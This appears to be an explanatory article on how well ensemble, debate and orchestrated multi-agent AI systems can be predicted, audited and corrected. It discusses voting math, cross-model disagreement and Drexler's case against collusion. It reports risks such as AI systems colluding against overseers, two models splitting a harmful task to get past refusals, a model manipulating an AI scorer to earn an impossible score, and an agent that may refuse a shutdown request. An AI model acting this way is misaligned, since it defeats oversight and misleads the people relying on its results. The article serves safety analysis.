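# Predictability and Auditability of Multi-Agent and Ensemble AI Systems

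## What composite AI systems are, and what it means to predict, audit and correct them

A composite AI system is one whose output depends on several components, each a model or an agent. The models are usually large language models, which generate text in response to text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as web search. The components may vote on an answer, discuss it, debate it before a judge, or divide the work. Developers build these systems partly to handle long tasks and partly in the hope that one component will catch another's mistakes.

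A composite AI system may benefit from disagreement among its components, but the extra components may also make it harder to predict, audit and correct. Both effects could occur, in different systems or even in the same one, so whether the extra components help depends on how they are arranged and on whether the aim is to predict, audit or correct the system.

### One clause, four arrangements

Suppose a tenant's lease says she forfeits her whole deposit if she leaves even a week early, and an advice service wants to know whether that clause is lawful where she lives.

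In an ensemble, the service sends the clause to five models, or to five copies of one model. Each answers without seeing the others' answers, and the system combines them, for example by majority vote, so four answers of "unlawful" beat one of "lawful". The record, if the service keeps it, contains the five separate answers and a tally that anyone can redo by hand, and the dissenting answer stays visible. Designs differ in how they combine the answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, built an ensemble that joins the outputs without comparing them. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, had a judge model pick the best candidate, which adds one more choice that an auditor would have to explain.

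Multi-agent debate starts the same way, but then lets the models read one another's answers. Suppose two models answer "unlawful" and one answers "lawful". In the second round, each receives the other two models' answers and reasons, and may change its own answer. After a set number of rounds, or once all three agree, the system reports the common or majority answer without using an outside judge. Kim and colleagues call this design decentralized because every agent can write to every other. The record is a transcript, which takes more care to read than a tally because a unanimous final answer may mean that the dissenting model corrected a mistake, or only that it adopted the majority's answer. An auditor has to go back to the first round to learn what each model concluded on its own.

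A judged debate assigns one model to argue that the clause is lawful and another to argue that it is not, regardless of what either would have answered if asked directly. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides. The debaters see the clause, the law and each other's arguments, but the judge may see only the exchange and the passages the debaters chose to quote. The record consists of the debaters' speeches, the verdict and any reasons the judge gave. The literature uses the word "debate" loosely. Tran and Kiela, for example, use it for a design without assigned sides, in which two models answer independently and criticise each other, and an aggregator returns the final answer.

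An orchestrated team divides the job instead of repeating it. A central agent, the orchestrator, sends one agent to find the tenancy statute, another to look for court rulings on deposits, and a third to read the rest of the lease for anything that qualifies the clause. Each works in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and may see little besides its own instructions. The orchestrator gathers the reports, asks for more if something is missing, and writes the answer. In the scheme of Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator's rules also determine whether it may overrule the workers, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

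The record of such a team is a series of instructions, searches and reports, and the answer can be wrong even when each of these is sound. For example, the orchestrator may never assign a worker to check whether the statute has changed since the tenant signed, in which case no worker has made a mistake. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a milder case. The lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

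### Predictability, auditability, correctability

Predictability is how well an observer can foretell what a system will do, from tests of its components or from its earlier runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and treats sameness of behaviour over repeated runs as a separate property, consistency. The wider sense suits composite systems better, because it is natural to test them piece by piece, and results for the pieces may not carry over to the whole. Consistency matters to predictability but is not the same thing. A system that calls the deposit clause unlawful in seven runs out of ten, month after month, is inconsistent, but an observer could predict quite accurately how a thousand runs will divide.

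Auditability is how far trustworthy records allow an outsider to reconstruct what the system did, why, and which component was responsible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system has it when someone reviewing its conduct can tell whether it kept to policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the behaviour from the evidence and checking it against the policy. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

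Nian and colleagues use the running example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues hold that in most deployed agent systems, nobody could answer these questions with confidence. This claim is more a judgement than a measurement, because their evidence comes from open-source projects and they did not examine commercial deployments.

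A system can keep logs and still be impossible to audit. A log entry may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. Or the log may contain the email that was sent but not an earlier draft that a policy check blocked, so the auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the check. Auditability therefore differs from observability, which refers to the traces and dashboards operators use to watch a running system. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five measurable dimensions, from the recovery of single actions to protection of the record against tampering. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned model, one that does what its makers intend, is unauditable inside a badly instrumented system.

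Correctability is how reliably someone can repair a known fault, or stop a running system, without causing new faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two related properties, recoverability and governability, to the usual list of reliability properties for systems that retain memory or act on their surroundings. ISO's specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers observing a system's state and the process and cost of transferring control. In a composite system, repair can be harder than stopping. Anthropic reported that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave. Its agents also run almost continuously, so an update may reach them at any point in their work. The company therefore runs the old and new versions side by side and shifts traffic gradually.

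A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Anthropic's agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added full tracing. Tracing let them diagnose failed runs but did not make the agents' decisions any more consistent. A system can also be predictable without being auditable. Suppose the advice service runs its five-model vote and keeps only the verdicts. If the vote has been wrong on about four clauses in a hundred for a year, and the mix of leases stays the same, the service can forecast next month's error rate rather well, but it has no record to show a tenant why it got her clause wrong. An auditable system can still be hard to correct, because even if the log shows exactly which instruction misled a worker, the rewritten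 instruction may mislead two others.

### A single model with the same computation

None of this counts for or against composite systems until they are compared with a single model given the same amount of computation. Comparing them with one model answering once is unfair, because a debate among several agents over several rounds calls a model many times. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as an ordinary chat. If such a system does better than a single answer, the extra computation may be the whole reason.

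*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for making such comparisons, distinguishes three ways to use that computation: more samples (many independent answers and a vote), more thinking (one long chain of reasoning) and more agents (at least one call takes another's output as input). Only the last involves communication. Five samples from one model, put to a vote, are therefore a borderline case. They form an ensemble of identical components, but they also serve as a single-model baseline for multi-agent debate.

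How many samples would be fair takes some arithmetic. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, with prompts of *c* tokens and answers of *ℓ* tokens, and let each agent from the second round on also read the latest answers of its *K* − 1 peers. The debate then costs *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens. One independent answer costs *c* + *ℓ*. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of independent answers that the same tokens would buy:

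*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* = *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*).

If three models debate the deposit clause over two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length (*r* = ½), *k* is 6 + 3 = 9. A fair comparison is therefore a vote among nine answers, not three. For five models over four rounds with the same *r*, the vote needs fifty answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that an evaluator might compare: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Two different designs cannot match on all six at once, so the evaluator has to declare beforehand which ones count. The declared resources need not match exactly. If the single model uses no more of them than the composite system and does at least as well, coordination has brought no gain. Coordination can be credited with a gain over a particular single model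 only if that model used at least as much and still did worse. Researchers match different resources. Tran and Kiela hold thinking tokens equal, excluding prompts and final answers, while Kim and colleagues match the maximum number of iterations, which gives a lone agent more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. This choice could change whether the same composite system outperforms a single model.

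There is also a theoretical argument for taking the single model seriously. Tran and Kiela apply the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that messages *M* derived from a context *C* cannot carry more information about the right answer *Y* than the context does, or *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). A single model that made perfect use of the full context would therefore do at least as well as a team working from messages. But real models lose relevant details in long or noisy texts, and there a team that filters and divides the material may do better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that communication can bring in new information only where the components hold different evidence. Agents that have each read different court rulings can give one another new evidence, while further rounds among three models that have all read the same lease add only computation.

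Single models are also opaque. Tran and Kiela describe a lone agent as keeping its intermediate steps latent within one chain of reasoning, whereas a team working in sequence has to write them out as messages. A single agent's behavior also varies between runs, since the differences Anthropic saw under identical prompts are a trait of agents in general. Anyone who calls a composite system opaque or erratic therefore has to show that it is more so than one model on the same budget.

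### Two systems in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run as an orchestrated team of sessions. Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes the feature as experimental and off by default. A lead session creates tasks and starts teammates, each a separate session with its own context window. Teammates claim tasks from a shared list and message each other directly through mailbox files, so the design combines an orchestrator with communication between peers.

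Several details affect how well a team can be predicted, audited and corrected. Once a user has switched the feature on, teams can form without anyone asking for one. A teammate that has to plan before acting sends its plan to the lead, but the software approves it on arrival without the lead reviewing it. An auditor could easily mistake this approval for a review. The teammate's edits and commands still go through permission prompts. The software deletes the team's configuration folder when the session ends, but the task list stays on the user's machine for a period the user controls. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate may refuse and explain why, but the user can still stop it directly.

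*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a March post on Microsoft's blog, announced two arrangements for Researcher, the research agent in the company's Copilot assistant. In Critique, one model plans the research and drafts a report, and another reviews and improves the draft before delivery. According to Microsoft's help page, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Claude revises it, and this is the default wherever Anthropic's models are enabled. In Council, which the help page limits to customers in an early-access programme, both models write a complete report separately, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. Council is closer to an ensemble without a vote than to a judged debate, because neither model argues an assigned side and the judge gives no ruling. The user gets both full reports and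 chooses between them or combines them, and so has to settle disagreements that Critique would deal with before delivery.

Some argue that disagreement between components protects against errors, because components that err in different ways expose mistakes a single model would have missed. Opponents answer that each added component introduces untested interactions and makes the system harder to predict, audit and correct. Others think the number of components matters less than how they are arranged, including what information each one has access to, which ones check the others' work, and whether anyone can intervene when something goes wrong.

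## The case that disagreement among components makes a system more robust

### Independent errors cancel in a vote

The mathematical argument for combining several fallible judgements dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the first jury theorem. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. The voters' errors are independent, so whether one voter is wrong does not affect the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd sizes, which rule out ties), and the probability approaches 1.

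The formula takes only a few steps. Suppose *n* components vote. Independent probabilities multiply, so the probability that one particular set of *k* components is right and the rest are wrong is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The number of such sets is C(*n*, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The majority is right whenever *k* is more than half of *n*, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

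Suppose each model in the advice service's ensemble judges a lease clause correctly 80% of the time. With three models, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. The majority is right in 94.2% of cases with five models and 98.0% with nine.

Adding two models to a single model changes the result only when both new models outvote the first. If each model is independently right 80% of the time, the new models correct a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.64 = 12.8% of cases and overturn a right one in 0.8 × 0.04 = 3.2%, so voting raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. When each model is right less than half the time, voting overturns right answers more often than it corrects wrong ones. Three models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

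The argument does not require a large enough ensemble to be infallible. The encyclopedia calls that part of Condorcet's conclusion untenable for real groups, but defends the more modest claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones.

Having more than two possible answers to a question should help the vote further, because components that err independently will often give different wrong answers. Liu (2026) tested this in *LLMs as a Jury* with four models from different developers. Each model answered every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel got 70.0% right. A vote among 32 answers per problem from one of its members, Qwen3-235B, got 43.3% right, using eight times as many model calls.

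Some of that gap reflects stronger models on the panel, so Liu also ran a comparison that held average accuracy equal. Panels of different models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on the same 30 problems, a difference of only about four or five problems. The advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The result supports the voting argument, but only on a few questions and not on every test.

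### Disagreement as a warning

How the components split also indicates how reliable an answer is. If the same three models are each right 80% of the time and can answer only "lawful" or "unlawful", all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so they agree in 52%. A unanimous answer is right 51.2/52 = 98.5% of the time. The service could send unanimous answers straight to tenants and flag the other 48% of cases for a housing lawyer.

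Reviewing every split vote is expensive, because it means reading nearly half of the clauses, but it covers most of the errors. The majority vote gets 10.4% of all clauses wrong, and split votes account for 9.6 of those percentage points, so a lawyer who reads only the split cases will see 92% of the vote's errors. When the models divide two to one, the majority is right in 38.4 of every 48 cases, or 80%. This is no better than one model on its own, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the two majority votes and leaves the evidence of a single model.

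Liu measured how well this works with real models. The table shows the panel's accuracy across all questions, how often all four models agreed, and their accuracy when they agreed.

| Test | Right on all questions | All four agreed | Right when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
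| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, ten options) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On all four tests, answers were more likely to be correct when the models agreed, but their accuracy came near the worked example's 98.5% only in mathematics. The GPQA figure is based on only 26 questions on which the panel was unanimous. The grader marked six of those answers wrong, but Liu found that two of them were correct and in a form the grader did not recognise.

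Agreement was also a useful signal for computer programs, which Liu counted as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on the same inputs. The four programs agreed on 147 of 164 problems, and 95.2% of the agreed programs passed a separate set of tests. On the 17 problems where the programs differed, 52.9% passed.

A system can also use disagreement to decide which problems need more computation. Liu had two models answer first and called the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

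A model's estimate of its own uncertainty is little help when the model is confidently wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model as a check. After one model answers a question, the researchers give the question and answer to the second model and use it to calculate how improbable each token of the answer is. In their illustration, the first model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns "1942" a low probability. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text.

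Gorbett and Jana scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's signal averaged 0.73 and the first model's own uncertainty averaged 0.59. In the most striking pairing, the second model's signal scored 0.896 and the first model's uncertainty scored 0.503. The second model did not need to be much more capable than the first. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models that companies now deploy.

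*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined two measures of uncertainty, how much a single model's answers to the same question vary and how much different models disagree. The combination usually beat methods based on one model's consistency alone. The paper's explanation is that the two measures can detect different problems. Varying answers from one model may mean that the question or the data is ambiguous, while conflicting answers from different models mean that at least one of them probably lacks some knowledge or ability.

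An operator can choose how much agreement to require. *Beyond human gold standards* describes a test in which up to eight models extracted facts such as sample size from research abstracts. As the required level of agreement rose, accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, but fewer abstracts reached that level. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct, but disagreement as strong evidence that somebody should look at it. The researchers found the first silently wrong translation in their testbed by accident, when a second model they had tried in order to save money disagreed with the first on one item.

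### Rivals have reason to expose one another

Voting and flagging deal with components that make mistakes, but K. Eric Drexler considers components that might deceive on purpose. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he asks whether people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems far more capable than they are without trusting any single system. The natural plan is to have the systems check each other's answers. A familiar objection is that they would collude. If a proposer and a critic both gain from deceiving the people who ask, the critic will approve the proposer's false answer.

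Drexler replies that collusion needs particular conditions, and that designers control most of them. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who share histories and goals, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know they are in this position. It is also easier when a plot can succeed without everyone's help. Drexler proposes reversing each condition.

Adding critics makes deception harder because a deceptive answer succeeds only if no critic reports it. Drexler gives no formula for this effect, but a simple calculation suggests it could be large. If each critic independently goes along with a deception 90% of the time, all 20 critics do so only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Independence is more plausible when the critics are diverse, since 20 copies of one model might all decide the same way. Adversarial roles reward a critic for exposing deception.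 If a system is fixed and keeps no memory of earlier questions, each interaction is a one-off, so neither side can later reward loyalty or punish betrayal. A critic given information only about its own task may also be unable to identify potential accomplices.

Drexler sees these as ordinary engineering choices, since a developer who wants good answers already has reason to collect competing proposals and have varied critics look for faults. Adding more untrusted components could therefore make the system safer if they are arranged in the right way. In 2025, Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adds restricted communication to the list. AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, and people make the main decision, which plan to follow, with the help of competing AI advisers. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in small steps while other systems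 monitor budgets and milestones and report to the people in charge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would be extremely hard to control, thinks designers are fooling themselves if they expect incentives to make much smarter AI systems betray each other when the systems would all do better by cooperating. Twenty such systems could model how the others are likely to reason and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate, or find a strategy that no human had considered. People could not join this bargain because they cannot model the systems well enough. Two systems with exactly opposite goals might be an exception, but Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods give developers enough control to produce such goals. He also worries that AI systems built to catch each other's deceptions would have to become good at reasoning about deception.

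Drexler claims only that designers can build some groups of AI systems that would resist collusion, so an example of a group that colludes does not refute him. The 2019 report also answers the appeal to superior intelligence. It argues that a system clever enough to infer that it has potential allies would also infer that it faces judges and competitors quite unlike itself, and that an attempt to collude with them could easily fail.

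Yudkowsky and Drexler come closer on weaker AI systems, but part of their dispute is about what people could achieve with systems too weak to outwit them. Yudkowsky accepts that less capable systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubts they could do enough to protect the world before someone built stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could be excellent at engineering design, planning and security testing, and that people could use them to build defences before stronger ones arrive.

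A middle view accepts Drexler's conditions but considers them hard to meet. On this view, a large, carefully designed ensemble might make collusion very unlikely, but two very capable debaters with few constraints would probably collude. A judged debate between two copies of one model lacks several of Drexler's safeguards because it has only two actors, they share a history, and each sees everything the other says. It does give the debaters opposing roles, which the theory of judged debate relies on.

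### Messages can be read

A large language model computes with billions of numbers that people mostly cannot interpret. In a 2019 report, Drexler accepts that such methods may remain opaque, but argues that people can still understand and control what a system does by managing what passes between its parts. In an orchestrated team, the agents mostly exchange text. For example, an agent that looks up a tenancy statute has to write down what it found, because the orchestrator cannot see inside it. If the agent misreads the statute, the mistake appears in a message that a lawyer can compare with the law.

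A single model can also write out its reasoning, but that text may leave out how the model reached its answer. In a team, if the orchestrator learns about the statute only from one agent's report, an auditor can read that report and see all the evidence about the statute that the orchestrator received. The data processing inequality, which counted against teams in the comparison with a single model, helps the auditor here by ruling out any other information from the statute search.

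An auditor can also correct one sentence in the statute agent's report, rerun the later steps several times, and see whether the advice to the tenant changes. Doing the same to a step inside a single model would require knowing which of its internal numbers represent that step. A designer can restrict the messages between agents, for instance by requiring the statute agent to return only the relevant section and its date.

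Disagreement makes the record even more useful. If one agent reports that a clause is lawful and another reports that it is not, an auditor knows where to start reading. A single model that weighed both possibilities might leave no sign of doubt.

### What each argument assumes

The voting argument assumes that each component is right more often than not and that the components err independently. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters who never influence one another can still make the same errors because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. For example, two models that never communicate might both have learned deposit law from the same outdated web page.

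Theorists can repair the independence assumption by considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same. This makes it harder to meet the assumption that each voter is right more often than wrong, because the evidence in those cases may be misleading. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes the practical requirement for voting as models that are usually correct but do not repeat each other's mistakes.

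Disagreement is a useful warning only if components rarely agree on the same wrong answer and their disagreements often indicate an error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* cautions that models with similar training data may disagree too little, and that open-ended questions can have several correct answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models differed most on texts that also divided human readers, so a disagreement over a lease clause, for example, may show that the clause is ambiguous. Flagging the clause helps only if a reviewer can tell ambiguity from error.

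Drexler's argument assumes that designers can give components different histories and opposing aims, and can limit what they know and what they tell each other, even when the components are more capable than the designers. It also assumes that a component gains more by exposing a deception than by joining it.

The argument from readable messages holds only if somebody reads the messages, the messages mean what they appear to mean and contain whatever led to the result, and no information travels by another route or in a hidden code.

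## The case that more components make a system harder to predict, audit and correct

Even a component that can correct another's mistakes can pass on its own. Critics of composite systems argue that each new component adds more ways for mistakes to spread, and that testers, auditors and engineers cannot keep up.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most detailed version of the argument. It leaves out risks that a single AI system would pose in much the same way. Besides composite systems, it covers agents that belong to rival companies and interact in a market, so some of its points don't apply well to a team of agents with one owner.

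### Interactions grow faster than components

A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of components. Three components make 3 pairs and ten make 45. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?* puts the number of OpenAI agents in a July 2026 attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, at about 1,200. A system with 1,200 components has 719,400 pairs.

Three agents together may produce a result that no two of them would, so a count of pairs understates the possible interactions. Ten components form 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 different groups of two or more, and testing each component alone covers none of these groups.

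These numbers are upper limits. The five models in the advice service's ensemble never exchange messages, and an orchestrator with nine workers that report only to it has nine links to watch out of a possible 45. The full count applies when any agent can message any other, as in multi-agent debate or a Claude Code team. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms.

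### Components that pass their tests can fail together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and whether anybody wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete.

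In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. Each would have passed a test on its own country's rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

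Game theory gives a reason to expect systems with more components to be harder to predict. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so developers can perfect a player in isolation. Players who want the same thing have no such guarantee. They may have many good solutions that are incompatible with each other, so one player's result depends on which solution the other chose. However, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating.

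Hammond and colleagues do not expect greater capability to help with conflict and collusion, and think it might make both worse. Conflict matters less in a system with one owner, because its components usually share a goal. Collusion is a serious concern because Drexler's argument for rival AI systems depends on preventing it. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge the view that designers can prevent collusion, but say that very few researchers have investigated whether safety schemes of this kind withstand it. Simple pricing programs have already learned to collude in simulations and, according to studies they cite, in the German petrol market.

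They conclude that aligning each agent is not enough. Capable agents may still produce disastrous results together, even if each does what its owner wants and the owners want very similar things.

Bariach and Law (2026) reach the same conclusion through a parable in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema. A hundred fishing boats hear a warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, but the ten that continue bring home the catch, which gives the other captains a reason to ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. They argue that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a whole, and that any shared environment will also contain agents with different values or none. A company that chooses all its own components can largely avoid such agents,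 so the parable has rather little bearing on composite systems. The claim that individually aligned agents may not be aligned as a group does apply to these systems, but the driving experiment is better evidence for it.

People can also do harm by combining components that are safe on their own. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker model with fewer restrictions. The combination succeeded far more often than either model alone, and testing each model separately would not have revealed this risk.

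### Small changes can have large effects

A system is easier to predict from its components if small changes in them make only small differences to the whole. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this holds for networks of agents, where a minor change to one agent, or to which agents communicate with each other, can transform the group's behaviour. They point to power grids, where the lines most likely to bring down the network are not always the largest or most heavily loaded. An auditor who watched only the busiest agents in a team could likewise miss the agents most likely to cause a failure. Hammond and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

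Agents that adapt to one another are also harder to predict. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, reliably finds the best strategy for a single learner under modest conditions, but several learners using it at once may cycle and never settle. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes typical as the number of learners grows, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. The best-known real example of such instability is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

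This is limited evidence about composite systems, because most of the research concerns simple learning programs in small, abstract games, whereas the language models in a team usually stay fixed while they work. Their messages can still create feedback loops, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

Hammond and colleagues say the most speculative part of their case is emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. One termite cannot build a mound but a colony can, and an observer who treats the mound as the colony's goal will predict its behavior well. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that each only promote engagement or filter unwanted posts, but together shift users' political views. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The nearest candidate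 since then is the July 2026 attack, in which agents formed teams unprompted, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

### Responsibility spreads

Even with a complete record, an auditor may find no component that plainly caused a bad result. For example, Hammond and colleagues note that unfairness small enough for an auditor to tolerate in each system can add up when several systems judge the same people. Suppose applicants for a flat go through four screening systems in turn, and each system approves one group at 95% of the rate for everyone else. If auditors accept a gap of that size, all four systems comply, but the group gets through the whole process at only 81% of the others' rate (0.95⁴).

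More agents also make liability harder to assign. Liability often depends on somebody having failed to take reasonable care, so even with one agent, perhaps nobody is liable if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it. With several agents, a court must also divide the responsibility. Hammond and colleagues think the existing rule of joint and several liability could help, because it lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. The rule still requires at least one responsible party. According to *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, a September 2026 article in Social Europe, liability rules require an actor, an action and a harm, and they fail when the causes are scattered across thousands of interactions.

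### A repair changes what the other components respond to

Suppose the advice service's engineers notice that the statute agent sends back too much text, and tell it to return only the relevant section. Its reports improve. But the agent that searches for court rulings had been finding case names in the notes around that section, so it now misses a ruling that would have changed the answer.

Hammond and colleagues discuss this kind of problem as distributional shift, in which a system operates in conditions unlike those it learned in. An agent's conditions include the other agents in its team, so repairing one agent can invalidate earlier tests of the unchanged ones. Stopping the system may be simpler than repairing it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses like those stock exchanges impose when prices move too violently, or a return to earlier strategies.

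Correcting a system also requires someone with the authority to change it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach anyone with the power to remedy the harm. This is easy enough when one company owns every component. But Microsoft, which runs Researcher, depends on Anthropic for changes to the model that revises the product's drafts.

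### Accidents and redundancy before AI

The argument is older than AI agents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to explain why some technologies have accidents that no safety measure seems to prevent. In an interactively complex system, components can affect one another in unplanned ways, outside the normal sequence of operation. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between components, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

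Perrow calls accidents "normal" in a system with both properties, meaning that its design makes them inevitable sooner or later, even if they are rare. Small failures, each with its own backup, combine in a way that no backup covers. Engineers usually respond by adding alarms and safeguards, but Perrow argues that these add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

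An experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes close to an AI version of this. They trained a small model on 120 invented documents, which mentioned that hidden instructions can manipulate language models, and then asked it to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When they told it that another AI system would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When they told it that a person would score them, it never tried. Because the training documents had mentioned the trick, the 4% is weak evidence of how often ordinary models would do this. But the AI scorer did give the model a way to cheat that a human scorer did not.

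The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to guards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more of them at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that extra guards might make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: an added guard may bring in a weakness that defeats all the others, for example by being the insider who opens the gate.
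- Social shirking: each guard may take less care because others are also on duty.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

All of these have plausible counterparts in composite systems. A fifth model may pass malicious instructions to the other four. An engineer may read a draft less carefully because a second model has reviewed it. A company that trusts its reviewing model may give the system riskier work.

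*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn) points out that Sagan's arguments show only that planners need to think carefully about the number of guards. They do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan accepts this.

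Perrow also thought complexity could be reduced. He believed better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and tight coupling in air traffic control. Composite systems vary a good deal in both. A five-model vote allows few unplanned interactions, and there is slack if a person reads the tally before anyone acts on it. A team of agents that sends emails or edits files as it goes fits Perrow's theory much better. Claude Code's automatic approval of teammates' plans, for example, removes a pause in which the lead might have caught a mistake.

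### What regulators have taken up

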